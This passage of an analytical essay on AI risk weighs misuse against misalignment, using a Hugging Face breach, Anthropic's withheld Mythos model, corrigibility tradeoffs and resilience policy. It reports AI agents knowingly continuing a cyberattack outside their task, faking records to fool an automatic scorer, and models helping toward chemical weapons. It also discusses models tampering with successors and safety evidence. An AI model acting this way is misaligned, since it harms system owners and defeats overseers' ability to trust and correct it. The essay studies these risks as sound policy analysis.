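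How the Hugging Face breach is classified depends heavily on the scheme used. Under Google DeepMind's definitions it was mainly misalignment, because at least some of the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and carried on. OpenAI's carelessness has no obvious place in that scheme, because only the AI's errors count as "mistakes".

SB 53 covers this kind of conduct, since the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but the harm was below the law's threshold because nobody died and no known damage came close to $1 billion. The law also covers some harmless incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether that includes agents that faked records to fool an automatic scorer. The event is therefore a clear example of misalignment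 for Google DeepMind, but California's law may not require a company to report it.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* traces SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act partly to voluntary promises in companies' frameworks. Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. Since February 2026 it has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, arguing that a careful company that paused might be overtaken by careless ones. That may be true, but a promise that depends on what competitors do protects the public less.

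### Why the main risk depends on the sorting rule

The schemes all have trouble with mixed cases, and this can change which danger looks bigger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that of 100 units of total risk, 40 are pure misuse, 30 are pure misalignment and 30 are mixed. In each mixed case, a person intends harm and the AI also goes beyond its instructions. For example, a criminal might tell an AI agent to rob one company, and the agent might decide to shut down a hospital's computers as a distraction.

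| Sorting rule | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Did a person intend harm? | 40 + 30 = 70 | 30 |
| Did the AI go beyond its instructions? | 40 | 30 + 30 = 60 |

Misuse is the main risk under one rule and misalignment under the other, though both assessors agree about every case. More generally, let pure misuse be $m$, pure misalignment $a$ and mixed cases $x$. The two rules disagree about which risk is larger whenever

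$$|m - a| < x$$

so the ranking is reliable only if the gap between the pure cases is larger than the number of units in the mixed group. With 65 units of pure misuse, 5 of pure misalignment and 30 mixed, misuse would be the main risk under either rule.

Defenders of step 5 therefore have to show that mixed cases are fairly unimportant, or that pure misuse contributes far more risk. The result also depends on how mixed cases are defined. If the people in the 30 mixed units were careless rather than malicious, as OpenAI was, sorting by intent would count only 40 units as misuse.

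Asking how much risk a measure would remove is more useful for deciding what to do. If each mixed case needs both a malicious person and a misbehaving AI, stopping every malicious person would remove 70 of the 100 units of risk, and making every AI stick to its instructions would remove 60. The figures add up to more than 100 because either measure would prevent the mixed cases.

Reports of real tests have the same problem. In February 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of actions that its models might take largely by themselves. In it, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons in some tests. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) understandably presented this as misuse. But Anthropic trains its models to refuse such requests, so a model that knowingly helps is also failing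 to behave as its developer intended.

### The decision to withhold Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. The Foundation for American Innovation's *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* reports that Anthropic thought the model could knock out software used by power plants, banks and armed forces. *How scary is Claude Mythos?* reports that Mythos could turn flaws it found in the Firefox browser into serious attacks 72% of the time, compared with 1% for an earlier model, Opus 4.6.

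Anthropic gave a dozen large technology and finance companies access to Mythos so they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. At the time of the announcement, developers had fixed only about 1% of the flaws it had found.

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because it was worried about what other people would do with the model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes the company's view that the risk from the model's own misaligned actions was "very low, but higher than for previous models". Keeping the model from the public would have been a poor remedy for misalignment, since Anthropic's own policy says that, in the near term, this danger is greatest inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with its successors and with the evidence about their safety. A company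 that avoids misuse by refusing to sell a model still faces this danger if it uses the model for its own research.

The same is true of Model 2, a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic uses internally and doesn't plan to release.

Anthropic later compromised by releasing a new model in two forms: Claude Fable 5, for general use, which blocks high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions. This makes sense as a defence against misuse, since most customers don't need help breaking into computers. It would protect much less against misalignment, because both forms use the same underlying model and could share any unintended aim it had acquired in training.

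Anthropic's August report left hacking out of its core threat models, even though hacking was the reason for the best-known release decision of the year. Mowshowitz finds this odd but understands the argument that hacking alone isn't catastrophic enough. The omission makes the company's assessments less useful for judging cases that combine human misuse with AI misbehavior, since hacking is the ability that both criminals and misbehaving agents have used most.

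Withholding a model can concentrate power, as the title of Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* suggests. Davidson and colleagues warned that a small group could use exclusive access to the most capable AI to seize power. A dozen firms repairing their software are not attempting that. But if companies restricted every dangerous ability to themselves and a few partners, they would reduce the risk from criminals while increasing the risk from those with access.

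### When safer AI is easier to misuse

Making AI obedient creates a similar tension, because the obedience that guards against a takeover also makes AI more useful to a tyrant. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think this tradeoff is inescapable, because alignment always means alignment with somebody. An AI that served only one company's goals would not protect anyone else, but one that gave weight to everyone's interests would not help some people subjugate the rest. However, people could use the same alignment techniques to give such an AI a different aim.

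Developers use learning from feedback to make models helpful, honest and harmless. People or another AI rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers that score well. Training for harmlessness makes misuse harder, but a helpful and honest model is also a more reliable source of dangerous information. Users often find prompts that get around the harmlessness training, and anyone who can train the model further can remove much of it cheaply.

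Another technique, representation engineering, changes the patterns of activity inside a model while it is running. Researchers can use it to make a model more honest or less inclined to seek power, or to do the opposite. It requires access to the model's internals, so for now the people who could misuse it are mainly developers, anyone who steals a model, and anyone who downloads one with public weights.

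Corrigibility creates the most direct conflict between preventing AI takeover and preventing misuse. A corrigible AI lets people correct its goals, which is very desirable if those goals are wrong. But a dictator who takes over the company that runs it can change its goals too. An AI that firmly resisted misuse would be safer in his hands, but more dangerous if its own idea of misuse was mistaken.

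Partial success at aligning AI could be worse than either complete success or complete failure, because developers might make AI obedient enough to carry out a long plan but not robust enough to refuse a malicious one.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung admit that their argument is speculative and covers only a few techniques. They also partly blame safety research for training models to be helpful and follow instructions. Companies would do this even if nobody had worried about a takeover, because customers want it. The misuse risk added by safety work is only the difference in risk between today's models and the ones companies would have sold without it, and that difference may be small.

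Some measures should reduce both risks. Robustness research aims to keep a model's behaviour stable when it receives unusual or hostile inputs, and it needn't make the model better at following a tyrant's wishes. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also favour methods of controlling AI that don't depend on alignment, and above all better governance. Governments could reduce racing between companies, require outsiders to assess a model before its release, clarify who is liable for harm, and make companies check who their customers are.

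Some policies involve a tradeoff. Publishing a model's weights lets independent researchers study its safety and stops a few companies from holding all the power, but it also gives the model to anyone who wants to misuse it. Society can do more about misuse than about a sudden takeover, because a would-be attacker needs money, equipment and accomplices. Good laws are unlikely to stop a system that is loose and is able and determined to disempower humanity.

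### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer defences that work wherever an attack comes from. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson argued in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that disputes about AI policy are really about whether AI is a normal technology. He concluded that it is not, because even its developers don't know what dangerous abilities will emerge, and that this could justify the government stopping companies from selling some products.

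In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that governments should instead invest in resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through emergency orders. A ban on releasing a model could do all three.

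Their main argument is that keeping dangerous AI from people who would misuse it won't work for long. Nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it was enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck, and they expect rivals to match the best models within months. To enforce a ban, governments would have to control which models people may publish, and perhaps which research. The United States similarly restricted encryption software because criminals might use it, but later gave up the restrictions. Encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

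Resilience has worked in computing. For years, anyone has been able to download automatic tools that find software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders used these tools too, and had better access to their own systems than attackers did. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to help hospitals, schools and power grids defend themselves in the same way. Against biological attacks, they suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures don't depend on whether the attacker used AI. They would also hinder an AI acting by itself, since a hospital that has fixed its software flaws is safer from both criminals and rogue AI agents.

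They concede that the early internet gave attackers a large advantage for a while, and that teenagers brought down major websites. They accept that testing before release can give defenders time, and they don't object strongly to controls on chip exports. They also admit that resilience requires many institutions to cooperate, which the American government does badly.

*The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) offers the best reply to the essay, although it isn't about the essay. Mythos was fairly easy to deal with because a few weeks' private access let companies repair their software. Human immune systems can't be repaired that way. Vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and systems for detecting new diseases take a long time to build, and resilience to every pathogen is nearly impossible. Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, so a government that discovers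 a danger afterwards may be unable to do anything about it.

This means resilience might arrive too late, in which case a delay of a few months could be valuable. It doesn't refute the case for resilience, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins want governments to start building biological defences now. They also warn that unprepared governments will overreact. In June 2026 the Trump administration banned worldwide access to Mythos less than two weeks after setting up a voluntary testing process, then lifted the restrictions at the end of the month.

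AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes a different objection to the earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology*. It predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and become so capable that calculations about what it can't do will no longer apply. If that happened, defences built for today's attackers would offer little reassurance. But this objection depends on a contested forecast, whereas the point about vaccines holds even if AI improves slowly.

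Resilience also protects people better against some existential outcomes than others. Stored food, spare equipment and isolated communities could all help after an engineered disease. They would help much less against a dictator with an automated army, who could seize the food and equipment. Preventing anyone from gaining exclusive command of the army is more useful against that danger.
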